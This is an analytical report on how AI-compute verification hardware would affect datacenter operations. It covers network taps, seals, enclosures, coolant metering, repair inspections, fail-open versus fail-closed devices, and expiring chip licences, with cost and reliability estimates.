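Poor work often shows up later as a link flap, in which a link drops and recovers, sometimes within milliseconds. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter. Status and Perspectives* (2026) lists dust in the light path of plug-in transceivers as one cause. Flaps seem to be much more common than permanent failures. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reproduces an industry projection in which a transceiver flaps once every 300,000 hours and fails permanently once every 10 million hours. At those rates, 16,000 links with a transceiver at each end would have a flap about every nine hours and a permanent failure about every 13 days.

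This projection comes from a conference slide of uncertain origin, and the paper's totals don't match its assumptions. By comparison, the Llama 3 run stopped for a network fault about every 37 hours. Either flaps are rarer than projected or many of them don't stop a job.

Some networks can already keep training jobs running when links flap. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (2026) describes clusters in which each chip's network card divides its traffic among four links, each to a separate set of switches. When a link fails, the card moves its traffic to the others. In one cluster, links between switches flapped constantly with almost no effect on training, and fixing them became a low priority. In a 50,000-chip training job at OpenAI, a faulty transceiver on a switch made four links flap repeatedly for a minute. Throughput fell by about 25% and then recovered fully.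 At the rental price used earlier, the lost throughput cost about $1,100, compared with about $40,000 for a nine-minute restart of the same job.

The same network can't tolerate a flap in the transceiver on the network card, because all four links run through that transceiver and the card's connections fail. The location of taps is therefore crucial. A verifier that taps the links between switches adds risk where the network can tolerate it. Cankaya already expects those links to be the lowest practical level for taps within a pod, because link budgets below that level are tight and many of the links are copper. Installers should also avoid running fibers from all four planes through one box, because a technician who disturbed the box could take down every path at once.

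Some networks can't reroute as easily. *OMRC* (2026) looks at data centers in which optical switches connect the network cards directly, with no ordinary switches in between. In these networks, traffic that avoids a failed link has to pass through another one, which uses extra bandwidth and adds delay. The paper proposes moving whole collective operations to planes that still work. A host with this kind of network would have more reason to object to a tap that caused frequent flaps.

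The host can also limit disruption during installation by having technicians work on one plane at a time. A job with four planes can then lose up to a quarter of its bandwidth but should keep running. Before putting links into service, Meta sends known test patterns through them and checks how many errors the receivers have to correct, according to OCP APAC Summit's *Proactive Link Management in AI Networks* (2025). Once the links are in service, Meta's automated system quickly removes unhealthy ones and sends them for repair. A host with a similar system would need to adjust its alarms after fitting taps. Otherwise the sudden drop in light could make thousands of working links look faulty, and technicians might replace good transceivers.

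Fitting taps during construction avoids most of this. The links carry no traffic yet, so a bad splice delays one test instead of interrupting a job. Choosing the right fiber at that stage also costs less. Cankaya estimates that specifying single-mode optics at purchase adds about 0.1% to the cost of a facility, while replacing multimode optics later costs about 1%. Replacement may become impossible with co-packaged optics, a newer design that builds the optical parts into the switch, where technicians can't swap them.

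Retrofitting taps everywhere would also compete with ordinary repairs for parts. Cankaya estimates that replacing one level of the compute network worldwide would take about 200 million single-mode transceivers. (He says this is based on today's 15 million H100 equivalents, but the total fits the 100 million he expects by 2027.) Forecasts put 2026 production of the two fastest types of transceiver at about 71 million. Manufacturers already struggle to meet demand, so a host could wait longer for spares if verifiers had ordered millions of the same part. Cankaya therefore proposes starting at the edge, adding storage taps over several months to a year, and fitting taps to the compute network over several years.

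### What prototypes have tested

Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Ulyssean built a prototype network tap in 2025 and Amodo built another in 2026, but they give no figures on lost light, errors or downtime for either one.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin used software to count traffic between two servers with two chips each. They were studying bandwidth limits, which could disrupt a host more directly than a tap would. They found that a limit of 1 megabyte per second between servers would make training too slow to finish in a reasonable time, but would leave room for the inference they tested. Image generation reached about 0.7 megabytes per second, so a busier image service could hit the limit. Loading a model exceeded it. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and would take 39 hours to load at the limit. They suggest making exceptions for loading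 models.

Lucid Computing is planning a more realistic test. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes installing monitoring devices on two eight-chip servers that run real work at a government-funded research institute. A programmable network card and a device that limits traffic will sit in the data path, and an independent team will try to defeat them. The company promises to publish the results, including failures. It has set targets for detection, measurement error and security flaws, but no limit on lost speed or downtime. Adding one would be easy, since the servers will be running real work anyway. Lucid Computing also reports that Amodo, in its review of the field, rated methods for assuring the installation of taps as "not on track".

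Small tests can reveal design mistakes, but they can't show that failures are rare. In Converge Digest's *Google's Ryohei Urata on Reliability for AI Data Centers*, Urata said of optical parts that hundreds of samples are not enough to establish a failure rate of 0.01%. If taps failed at that rate, a test of 300 would have a 97% chance of finding no failures. If they failed ten times as often, the chance would still be about three in four. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need to test about 30,000 taps without a failure.

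## Can seals and enclosures get in the way of cooling and repairs?

Seals are too small to affect cooling, but they can delay repairs if someone has to watch a technician break them. A metal enclosure around the racks can hinder both cooling and repairs.

### What a seal shows

A seal shows whether someone has opened a door or a case. Most seals don't lock anything, so a technician with wire cutters can remove one in seconds, but can't put it back without leaving traces.

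A loop seal is a wire or optical fiber that runs through a latch and ends in a numbered fastener. An adhesive seal covers the seam of a server's case and tears if someone opens the case. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests casting a monitoring device's electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles. Inspectors would know the particles' random pattern, so they could see whether someone had replaced the casting.

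*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) explains that the protected boundary can surround a chip, a server, a rack or something larger. One design derives a secret key from tiny irregularities in the enclosure's material. Opening the enclosure corrupts the key, so the device can no longer sign reports for the verifier. The verifier would then have to register the device again, even after an innocent repair.

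Inspectors and cameras can show what a seal can't, such as who broke it and what they did next. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and finds that seven include on-site inspectors and five include tamper-proof cameras.

### Moving air through a sealed rack

Warming a cubic meter of air by 1 °C takes about 1.2 kilojoules, so the heat air removes, in kilowatts, is about 1.2 × airflow (in cubic meters per second) × temperature rise (in °C). An eight-chip server that draws 10 kW and warms the air by 15 °C needs about 0.56 cubic meters per second. If a panel in front of the vents cut the airflow by 20%, the air would warm by almost 19 °C.

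If a seal or enclosure restricted airflow, the server's fans would usually speed up to compensate. A fan's power use rises with roughly the cube of its speed, so a fan that turns 10% faster uses about a third more power. An adhesive seal of 10 square centimeters would cover less than 1% of the server's front, and installers could put it on a seam, away from the vents.

A blocked aisle does more harm because the servers start to draw in their own exhaust. If a share r of the air entering a server is its own exhaust, the intake air is warmer than the supply air by r/(1 − r) times the server's temperature rise. With a quarter of the air recirculating and a 15 °C rise, the intake air is 5 °C warmer. AMD describes how operators prevent this by closing off the hot aisle with panels, doors and sometimes a roof. An inspector who propped open one of those doors, or a new cage that left a gap in the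 panels, could let the hot air back in.

MIRI proposes a more demanding enclosure to stop a dishonest host from sending data by radio or ultrasound. Sheet metal would surround a pod of eight racks on at least five sides, and air, cables and cooling water would pass through conduits with at least two right-angle bends. The raw steel would cost only about $310 to $445 per enclosure, but providing enough airflow is harder. If each rack draws 150 kW, the pod gives off 1,200 kW of heat. AMD says liquid cooling removes 60% to 80% of a rack's heat, so air would have to remove the other 240 to 480 kW. That would take 13 to 27 cubic meters of air per second if the air warms by 15 °C.

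At a brisk 5 meters per second, that much air needs an inlet of about 3 to 5 square meters, roughly the size of one and a half to three doorways, and an outlet of the same size. The air loses perhaps 18 pascals of pressure at each sharp bend, or about 70 pascals if there are two bends on the way in and two on the way out. Halving the area of the openings would quadruple the pressure loss. Server fans are meant to push air through servers rather than ducts, so the enclosure would probably need its own fans, and their failure could overheat all eight racks. MIRI recognizes that heavy airflow and cabling make high-grade shielding difficult, so it settles for simple conduits backed up by metal meshes and radio jamming.

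The host could avoid most of this by cooling the air inside the enclosure, so that only water crosses the enclosure's wall. Rear-door heat exchangers, which are radiators mounted on the backs of racks, return air to the room at close to its original temperature. AMD gives a limit of about 100 kW per rack when these doors are combined with liquid cooling on the chips, so they would not be enough for the densest racks. The doors also have to swing open for service, which a tight cage could prevent.

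### Measuring coolant without cutting the pipe

A liter of water absorbs about 4.2 kilojoules for each degree it warms. To remove 120 kW from a rack while warming by 10 °C, water has to flow at about 2.9 liters per second. A verifier could measure the flow and temperature rise to check whether the heat leaving a hall matches the power the host reports.

A clamp-on ultrasonic meter can measure flow from outside the pipe. Two sensors send sound pulses with and against the current, and the difference in travel time gives the speed of the water. At 1 meter per second, over a path that runs 10 centimeters along the pipe, the difference is about 90 billionths of a second. Errors of 1% to 2% are typical on a straight metal pipe full of liquid, but they grow near bends and bubbles. Rubber hoses absorb sound, so the sensors belong on the pipes that feed a row of racks, not the hoses inside a rack.

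An inline flow sensor can be more accurate, often within 0.5%, but a technician has to drain a section of pipe and cut into it. This leaves two new joints that could leak, and metal shavings that could clog the cold plates, whose channels are a fraction of a millimeter wide. A sensor with a spinning rotor also uses some of the pump's pressure, reducing flow to every rack on the loop. Electromagnetic sensors avoid this pressure loss but need a conductive liquid. Many require at least 5 microsiemens per centimeter, and MIRI gives 10 as typical for treated coolant, so the margin is small.

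The extra accuracy of inline sensors is often wasted, because a total temperature sensor error of 0.2 °C on a 10 °C rise already puts the heat calculation off by 2%. For an existing hall, clamp-on meters are the better choice. Inline sensors make sense only when the manufacturer builds them into new pipework.

A mistake that stops the flow in a coolant loop can quickly overheat chips. Suppose a chip gives off 1 kW, and its cold plate and the liquid inside it absorb 400 joules for each °C they warm. Without flow, they warm by 2.5 °C per second, so a chip that normally runs at 60 °C would reach 90 °C, where it slows itself down, in about 12 seconds. The figures vary between designs, but a host would have only seconds to restore the flow. In synchronous training, the slowed chips would hold up the rest.

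Small leaks are the opposite problem, because they can go unnoticed. *Reliability Considerations for the Operation of Large Accelerator User Facilities* (2016), which is about particle accelerators, reports that leaking cooling water is a leading cause of equipment failure and that a small leak can do a lot of damage before anyone finds it. A sealed case could hide a leak for longer. The host could fit leak sensors inside the case, but their cable would be one more wire leaving the case for the verifier to check.

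MIRI also wants a gap in the cooling water, because ultrasound travels well through a filled pipe. It suggests letting the coolant fall through open air into a transparent tank inside the enclosure. Falling water loses its pressure, so another pump would have to restore it, and if that pump failed, the flow to eight racks could stop. The open surface would also let in air and dust. It would be safer to put the tank on the building's side of a heat exchanger and keep a closed, clean loop for the chips, but the verifier would then have to check whether sound can pass through the exchanger.

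### How many seals would repairs break?

A site with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers. At the rate that Salpekar and colleagues measured at Meta, 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, it would have about 29 interruptions a day. Some of these can be fixed by a restart, without a technician opening anything. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites one set of large jobs in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures, and a study of 256 chips in which a restart could fix 73%. At those rates, the site would need 8 to 22 repairs a day.

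Other sources give similar numbers. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM saw hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month in its AI systems, and that many failures needed repair by the vendor. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster whose daily failure rate fell from 2% to 0.1% as engineers fixed recurring faults. The table assumes both rates refer to servers. Its last row uses the newer racks that Quirk and colleagues modeled. These racks have only two chips per tray, so the site would have 50,000 trays.

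| Basis of the estimate | Failure rate | Servers or trays opened per day |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's 32,000-chip job, minus failures that a restart fixes | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 8–22 |
| IBM's clusters | 2–5% per month | 8–21 |
| BlueLM's cluster, after fixes | 0.1% per day | 13 |
| BlueLM's cluster, at first | 2% per day | 250 |
| Racks with two-chip trays | One failure per tray every 20,000 hours | up to 60 |

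Twenty a day is a reasonable middle estimate for a settled site. It could be too low, since Meta's own figure of one failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips would mean 80 interruptions a day instead of 29. Judging by the BlueLM figures, it would be better to seal the servers after a new cluster's early failures have passed, because technicians could otherwise break hundreds of seals a day.

If each repair breaks one seal on the rack door and another on the server, 20 repairs a day would break 40 seals, or about 14,600 a year. With four servers to a rack, the site would have about 15,600 seals in place. That is about two-thirds of the number the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has installed at nuclear facilities worldwide, which is more than 23,000 according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty.

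Some seals would be broken more often than others. *AIReSim* (2026) cites earlier research in which a small share of servers caused most failures, and BlueLM's engineers found that machines that had failed before were more likely to fail again, even after repair. At Meta, 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations came from only seven servers. An inspector might therefore see the same few seals broken repeatedly, which could look suspicious even though it is normal. A dishonest host could also use a server's history of failures as an excuse to open it often.

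Some seals would break by accident. If technicians damaged one seal in a thousand each month, the site would have about 16 unexplained breaks. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate violation. Harack and colleagues make a similar point about chips that stop responding, because chips often need maintenance or die. The parties would need to agree in advance on how many accidental breaks are normal.

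### Who has to be there when a seal breaks?

Suppose an inspector attends every repair, which takes two hours on average, including the walk and handling the old and new seals. Twenty repairs a day would then take 40 inspector hours, less than the 48 that two inspectors on duty around the clock would provide. But if failures come at random and repair times vary widely, a standard queueing formula shows that with two inspectors on duty, three-quarters of repairs would have to wait, and the average delay would be about four and a half hours. With four on duty, the average delay would fall to about five minutes. Keeping four on duty at all times takes about 17 people working 40-hour weeks.

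These delays would rarely stop a training run if the host had spare servers ready to take over, but they would keep broken servers out of use for longer. At 20 failures a day, each extra day of waiting means another 20 idle servers, or 160 chips, which would cost about $615,000 a month at the rental price used earlier. Repairs that depend on a vendor may already take days, and an inspector who came at the same time as the vendor would add little delay.

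The table compares this rule with four alternatives. The hours are rough estimates for 20 repairs a day.

| Rule | Verifier's staff hours per day | Effect on repairs |
|---|---|---|
| An inspector attends every repair | 96 (four on duty) | Minutes of delay, or hours with fewer staff |
| The host breaks the seal and reports it; inspectors recheck one server in ten | 4 | No delay, but rechecked servers go down again |
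| A remote inspector watches by camera for half an hour | 10 | Usually minutes of delay |
| The host swaps in a sealed spare; inspectors attend weekly repair sessions | 10 | No delay for the swap; up to a week for the broken server |
| Guards check people and equipment at the door of the hall | 48 (two on duty) | A search on each entry and exit |

Letting the host break the seal is the least disruptive rule, but the verifier must then check whether the technician added anything. According to MIRI, if a share p of the servers hides something and inspectors thoroughly check n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If 5% of a month's 600 repairs were dishonest, checking 60 of them would catch at least one about 95% of the time. Thorough checks are disruptive too. MIRI notes that opening a server always causes downtime, and that destroying ten racks to examine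 them would cost tens of millions of dollars each time.

Cameras save inspectors a trip, but a host could stage what they show. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) consider remote video cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, for example with AI-generated footage. They also describe a 2026 US indictment alleging that smugglers fooled visiting inspectors with non-working replica servers carrying copied serial-number labels. An inspector on site could at least have checked whether the servers worked, while a remote one would have to ask the technician to show that they work, which makes the repair longer.

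Sealed spares would let inspectors work on a schedule even though servers fail unpredictably. Inspectors would examine the spares in a batch and seal them in a store inside the perimeter, and a technician could install one at any hour and record the seal numbers. The examination could be slow. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for checking critical hardware before first use, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests. Broken servers would wait in a locked room for the weekly session. At 20 failures a day, about 140 would accumulate between sessions, or 1.1% of the site's servers. The host may need at least that many spares anyway, because Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, projects that large systems need 5% to 20% extra capacity to cope with chip failures.

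The larger the sealed space, the less useful a seal is to the verifier, because technicians must break it more often to make repairs. With 20 repairs a day, they would open each server about once every 20 months on average, each rack of four servers every five months, and each cage of eight racks every 20 days. They would enter the hall more than 20 times a day, so a seal on its door would be useless. The hall would need guards and cameras instead, and technicians could then work on any server inside without breaking a seal.

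*Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* describes a version of this, with tamper-evident cameras that outside parties could access. This approach would suit the design by Cankaya and colleagues, which taps only the wires between the cluster and the outside world. Cankaya's system overview also requires guarding, access control and inspection, and doesn't rely on seals alone. The verifier would have to trust the search at the door, since a technician might carry in something as small as a flash drive.

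Guarding a hall also takes up technicians' time. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* lists restricted physical access among the constraints on where such facilities are useful. If a site makes about 20 repairs a day, two technicians attend each one, and each technician is searched for five minutes on the way in and again on the way out, the searches take almost seven hours of technicians' time a day. They take longer if someone has to go back out for a forgotten tool.

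An enclosure that nobody may open would be far worse, so any enclosure around AI chips must be possible to open for repairs, whatever its boundary. If the host had to discard a whole server for every failed part, it would lose 20 servers a day and replace more than half of its servers in a year. At the $30,000 per H100 chip that Baker and colleagues use, the chips in those servers would cost $4.8 million a day.

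For most sites, the best approach is probably to keep sealed spares inside a guarded hall and let the host break a seal immediately in an emergency. The verifier would get its evidence from the spares, the cameras and the weekly sessions, and no repair would have to wait for an inspector.

### Shielded rooms and emergencies

Shielding makes entry slower because a door in a radio-proof wall needs a continuous metal seal around its edge. Dirt or a bent contact strip can break the seal, so staff have to clean and test it. Metal meshes over air vents also collect dust, which gradually reduces airflow. If the verifier added MIRI's jammers inside the enclosure, technicians' radios and wireless leak sensors might not work there.

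Some shielding would require moving the racks. MIRI suggests putting a tempered glass plate under each rack to expose tunneling from below, since the glass would shatter if someone drilled into it. AI racks can weigh around three tonnes, so in a working hall the host would have to shut each one down, disconnect its power and coolant, and lift it. In a new hall, installers could put the plates down before the racks.

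Enclosures can also make a fire more dangerous. Smoke inside a closed cage may take longer to reach a detector on the hall's ceiling, and a solid roof can keep water or extinguishing gas away from the fire. Each enclosure with a roof would therefore need its own detectors and suppression outlet. Extinguishing gas also displaces oxygen, as it did in the sealed hall at AWS in Frankfurt, so anyone inside must be able to open the door without a key.

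AMD notes that the panels around a hot aisle already have to meet fire codes and leave a way out, and a verifier's cage would need to do the same. Emergency power switches and coolant shut-off valves should stay outside the sealed area. If one has to be inside, the seal should be weak enough to tear by hand. Staff must also know that they can break the seal first and report it later, because a technician who hesitates to break a treaty seal while a coolant pipe sprays water onto live equipment could be hurt.

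## What should happen when a monitoring device fails?

In most cases the data center should keep running while the host and verifier record the failure and follow steps they agreed on beforehand. A device is fail-open if the facility keeps running unmonitored when the device fails, and fail-closed if the monitored activity stops. Electrical engineers use "open" in almost the opposite sense, because an open circuit carries no current and a breaker that "fails open" cuts the power. A network engineer and an electrician could therefore interpret "fail open" in opposite ways, so an agreement should state whether the servers keep running when a device fails.

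### Which devices fail open

Clamp-on sensors, cameras and seals fail open, meaning work continues when one breaks, unless the rules require the host to stop. A passive splitter also nearly always fails open, since only a broken fiber or splice would cut the live link. When a device in the path of power or data fails, it blocks whatever passes through it unless installers have added a bypass.

| Device | What a failure stops | What keeps the servers running |
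|---|---|---|
| Clamp-on sensor, camera, seal | Nothing | No extra hardware |
| Passive splitter | Nothing, unless the fiber breaks | A second path for the traffic |
| Active tap, warden | The link | A bypass relay or optical switch |
| Inline meter, power-line filter | One feed to the racks | The second feed, or a bypass switch |
| Chip that needs a licence | The chip | Licences stored in advance |

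When a tap loses power, a bypass relay connects its input directly to its output. Until then, an electromagnet holds the relay away from that position, and a spring pushes it back when the magnet releases. On optical links, a small mechanical switch does the same with light. These switches typically take about 10 milliseconds. A tap that crashes but still has power also needs a watchdog, a timer that triggers the bypass when the tap stops sending it regular signals. The watchdog can add a delay of up to about a second.

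The link is down for longer than the switch takes to move, because the transceivers at both ends have to lock onto the signal again, which can take several seconds on fast links. A training job can continue after this if its connections stay open. In the InfiniBand protocol, which many AI clusters use, a network card waits 4.096 microseconds × 2ⁿ before resending lost data. With n set to 20 and seven retries, both common settings, it stops retrying after roughly 30 seconds. That leaves time for the link to return, and is shorter than Meta's 60-second timer for a stalled exchange. At the rental price used earlier, a five-second stall of 16,000 chips costs about $120, compared with about $13,000 for a nine-minute restart. Some cards drop their connections as soon as the link goes down, though, so a host should test for this before accepting active taps on the training network.

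On optical links, engaging the bypass can cause an outage. A working active tap retransmits the signal, but a bypassed one does not, so light from the original transmitter has to cover the whole link. It also passes through two optical switches, which might each lose 0.5 dB. A 400G link with patch panels has only about 1.1 dB to spare, so it could work for years with the tap running and fail when the bypass engages.

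When a warden fails, a bypass restores the link, but users still have to reconnect, as they would if the warden had restarted and lost its records.

Servers can usually keep running through a power gap of about 20 milliseconds. Semiconductor switches can transfer a load in 4 or 5 milliseconds, but many mechanical ones are too slow. A hand-operated bypass can connect the new path before it disconnects the old one, which suits a planned replacement but not a sudden failure. The capacitors in a filter can also short-circuit. This would trip the upstream breaker, and a bypass would help only after something had disconnected the faulty filter. For meters and filters, the simplest protection is the second feed that many racks already have, as long as the verifier never fits untested devices to both feeds at once.

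### The host's case and the verifier's case

The host's argument for fail-open devices is mainly about cost. Stopping 16,000 chips costs about $85,000 an hour, and the host may have done nothing wrong. A device that can stop the facility is also a target, because a hacker or a hostile verifier could trigger it on purpose.

Routine repairs can trigger a fail-closed mechanism too. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes pods in which each chip communicates only with a fixed set of others, and the chips shut off if they detect new firmware or an extra chip. Because chips in large clusters fail fairly often, the pod would have to accept replacements, and the paper lists how to do this securely as an open question.

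The verifier's argument is that the host loses nothing when a device fails open, so it has little reason to hurry the repair. The verifier also can't go back and observe what it missed, a problem nuclear inspectors face when their surveillance has gaps. Either party could benefit from a failure at a convenient moment, so the verifier can't assume every gap is an accident.

The dispute over whether monitoring devices should fail closed is about chips that are allowed to run. Fail-closed devices cause little disruption where the agreed state is "off". If an agreement required a host to leave 20,000 chips idle, a lock that failed closed would interrupt nothing.

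For those chips, the verifier can get much of what it wants by attaching consequences to the host's response rather than to the failure. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or that an agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. A host would be refusing to cooperate if it turned away a technician sent to replace a broken tap, but not merely because the tap broke.

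A device failure would also rarely leave the verifier with no evidence. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of evidence, including network taps, power sensors, interviews and whistleblower programs. If a tap fails while the power sensors still work, the verifier loses detail but can still see roughly how hard the chips are running. This argument is weaker early on, when a verifier may have only one or two layers in place.

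### Keep running and record the gap

In a middle approach, the data center keeps running, both parties log when the monitoring gap starts and ends, and the response escalates as the gap gets longer. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Length of the gap | Response |
|---|---|
| Under an hour | A spare device takes over, and both parties log the gap |
| An hour to a day | The host's technician fits a sealed spare, and the host sends fingerprints of its own records |
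| A day to a week | Inspectors visit, replace the device and recheck the stored records |
| More than a week | The verifier gives notice, for example 72 hours, before the host has to suspend the affected work |

The verifier receives no hashes from the tap during a gap, so the recheck needs some preparation. The host could compute its own hashes and send them immediately. These wouldn't prove that the host's records are complete, but they would prevent it from inventing different records a week later, and inspectors could compare the records with the power readings for the same hours.

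The thresholds should be in chip-hours, because length alone is a poor measure of how serious a monitoring gap is. The 54 days of Llama 3 training that Meta reported used about 21 million chip-hours. A pod of 256 chips would need more than nine years to do that much computing, while a site with 100,000 chips would need less than nine days. If one pod goes unmonitored for a week, the gap is 43,000 chip-hours, and it would reach the same size in 26 minutes if the whole site went unmonitored. The thresholds should also apply to a running total over several months, so that many short gaps add up.

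A monitoring gap at the facility's edge needs a stricter rule than a gap elsewhere. Cankaya argues that if edge taps could capture all traffic perfectly, a verifier would need no others, so the verifier loses the most when an edge tap fails. Edge devices are also the cheapest to duplicate.

Suspension should be the last response, used only after notice and with more than one party's consent. Notice gives the host time to save a checkpoint and finish repairs. Baker and colleagues urge caution with monitoring tools that also serve as enforcement tools, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

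### One device or two

Suppose a synchronous job on 16,000 chips needs 100 links, each with an active tap. Each tap fails once every 100,000 hours on average, so about 8.8 fail per year. The verifier's technician replaces a failed tap within 24 hours. If the taps fail open, then in the worst case every switch to the bypass crashes the job and delays it by nine minutes.

Suppose each link has a twin with its own tap, either link can carry all the traffic, and moving the traffic doesn't stop the job. Two unrelated failures would overlap on the same pair only about once in 250 years. Shared causes, such as a firmware bug or a common power supply, matter much more. If 5% of failures take out both taps, the pair fails about 0.4 times a year.

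| Design | Tap failures per year | Stoppages per year | Time stopped per year | Link-hours unmonitored | Cost of stopped chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tap, fail-closed | 8.8 | 8.8 | 210 hours | 0 | $18 million |
| One tap, fail-open | 8.8 | 8.8 | 1.3 hours | 210 | $110,000 |
| Two taps, fail-closed | 17.5 | 0.4 | 11 hours | 0 | $900,000 |
| Two taps, fail-open | 17.5 | 0.4 | 4 minutes | 11 | $6,000 |

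Even with two taps, the fail-closed design disrupts the host about eight times as much as a single fail-open tap. The fail-open tap leaves the verifier without monitoring for only 210 link-hours a year, about 0.02% of the total. Two fail-open taps are the best choice for both parties if the host has the spare links, though they need twice as many repairs as one. The verifier could reduce failures that affect both taps at once by buying them from different manufacturers.

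Duplicate taps help only if one working tap is enough. A verifier might want two taps so that it can compare their readings. If the job had to stop whenever either one failed, there would be about 17 stoppages and 410 hours of lost time a year, which is worse than with one tap.

The figures for fail-open taps also depend on the bypass working. A bypass may sit unused for years, and if it sticks, the tap fails closed. If one in ten bypasses stuck, the single fail-open tap would cause about 21 more hours of stoppage a year, costing $1.8 million. The host should therefore trigger every bypass during maintenance windows and check that the link comes back.

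An estimate like this also helps the parties judge how many failures are normal. If the taps fail 8.8 times a year on average, the chance of 16 or more failures in a year is about 2%. The agreement could call for a joint review at 16 failures in a year, without treating any single failure as suspicious.

### Chip licences that expire

The strongest fail-closed proposals put the stop inside the chip, where a technician can't wire around it. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, describes "operating licenses", under which a chip depends on a key that the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews, and points out that similar hardware licences are already in commercial use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents them as a pause button for governments or international bodies. If officials stop issuing licences, the chips stop or slow down severely when their current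 ones run out.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a version that chip makers could deliver as a firmware update. A licence is a small signed file that allows one particular chip a set number of clock cycles. His example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The chip counts down, halts at zero and checks its memory for another licence. It could store several to avoid needless interruptions.

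Stored licences protect the host, but they also let it keep computing after a regulator has stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. The chip also has to record which licences it has used, perhaps with tiny fuses that it can blow but never restore. It may have room for only tens or hundreds of these records. With room for 100 and a new licence every week, it would run out after about two years. Larger licences would help, but each would have to last at least 18 days for the chip to work for five years, and a verifier would then need that long to stop it. A chip loses the rest of its current licence whenever the power goes off, so frequent reboots would use up the records faster.

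A later design builds the check into the chip's circuits. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes thousands of small security blocks, each responsible for a simple operation the chip can't do without, such as routing data. A block generates a random number, an outside authority signs it, and the block adds to its allowance if the signature is valid. When the allowance runs out, the block stops its part of the chip. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch. The design works this way because no one can reliably send an "off" signal to a hidden chip without an internet connection.

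He includes several safeguards against accidental shutdown. Licences would be valid for days, so that engineers have time to restore a broken connection, and in an emergency new licences could arrive by satellite or on a storage device carried to the site. The authority would keep encrypted backups of its signing keys in different places, because chips would stop permanently if it lost every copy. The blocks should add few hardware faults. Even 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100, so chip failures would rise by about 0.5% if faults are proportional to area.

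Power cuts are the weak point, because each block's allowance returns to zero when the chip powers on, and the new random numbers make it impossible to prepare licences in advance. After a site-wide outage, 16,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would need 160 million signatures before training could resume. An authority that signed 10,000 a second would take almost four and a half hours, and the idle chips would cost about $380,000. If the connection to the authority was also down, the licences' days of validity would not help. Designers could shorten the wait by letting one signature cover all the requests from a chip, but each block would then need extra circuitry.

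Petrie also suggests circuits that reset the allowance when they detect a voltage glitch, since attackers use glitches to skip security checks. An ordinary voltage dip in the data hall might look similar and could affect thousands of chips at once.

Under some proposals, such as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, a chip whose licence expires may keep running at reduced capacity instead of stopping. That helps with inference, but a synchronous job could slow to the speed of that chip until someone identified it, which could be more disruptive than restarting on a spare.

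Staggering licence expiry dates doesn't protect synchronous training either. If 16,000 chips renewed weekly at random times, and only when their licences ran out, a one-hour failure of the licensing service would leave about 95 of them unlicensed, enough to stop the job. Renewing early solves this, because a chip that tops up a seven-day allowance every day always has about six days left. Petrie's hardware design permits this, since each licence adds to the existing allowance.

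NVIDIA, whose chips these licences would control, rejects any such mechanism. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls kill switches "single points of failure" and "a permanent flaw beyond user control". The post is mainly concerned with hackers and hostile governments, and NVIDIA has a commercial interest in reassuring customers, but the objection applies equally to accidents. Petrie's thousands of blocks make it hard to run a chip without a licence, but they don't protect against licences failing to arrive, because every block needs one. Protection against an accidental shutdown has to come entirely from the authority and its connection to the chips.

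The authority's rules can also stop chips by accident. One proposed location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a server, because a slow reply may mean the chip is far away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that regulators could assume the worst when the timing can't rule out a forbidden location, and it lists false positives that disrupt users as an open problem. If renewal depended on this check, network congestion could stop chips that had never moved.

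The Chip Security Act, a US bill on tracking the location of exported AI chips, explicitly forbids kill switches, according to *The Chip Security Act* by the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that the bill also requires the government to assess secondary tools, such as chip throttling, which could become mandatory within two years.

An international version would need several signers. If there are three, and each is unreachable 0.1% of the time, independently of the others, then requiring all three signatures would make renewal impossible for about 26 hours a year. Requiring any two would reduce that to under two minutes. Petrie's firmware paper mentions a two-thirds rule as a defense against stolen keys, and it would also prevent one government from shutting down another's chips by not signing. A host should not accept licences on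 working chips without a rule like this and several days of stored allowance.

### Rolling out devices and taking them out

Cankaya's phased rollout would begin with a small inference-only pilot, which would reveal little about failure rates. If a group of devices runs without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the mean time between failures is at least a third of their combined running time. For ten taps that run for a month, that minimum is only about 2,400 hours. To support the 100,000 hours in the example above, 100 taps would have to run for four months without a failure. A small trial can also miss problems that appear only at scale, as OpenAI's test of its telemetry service did.

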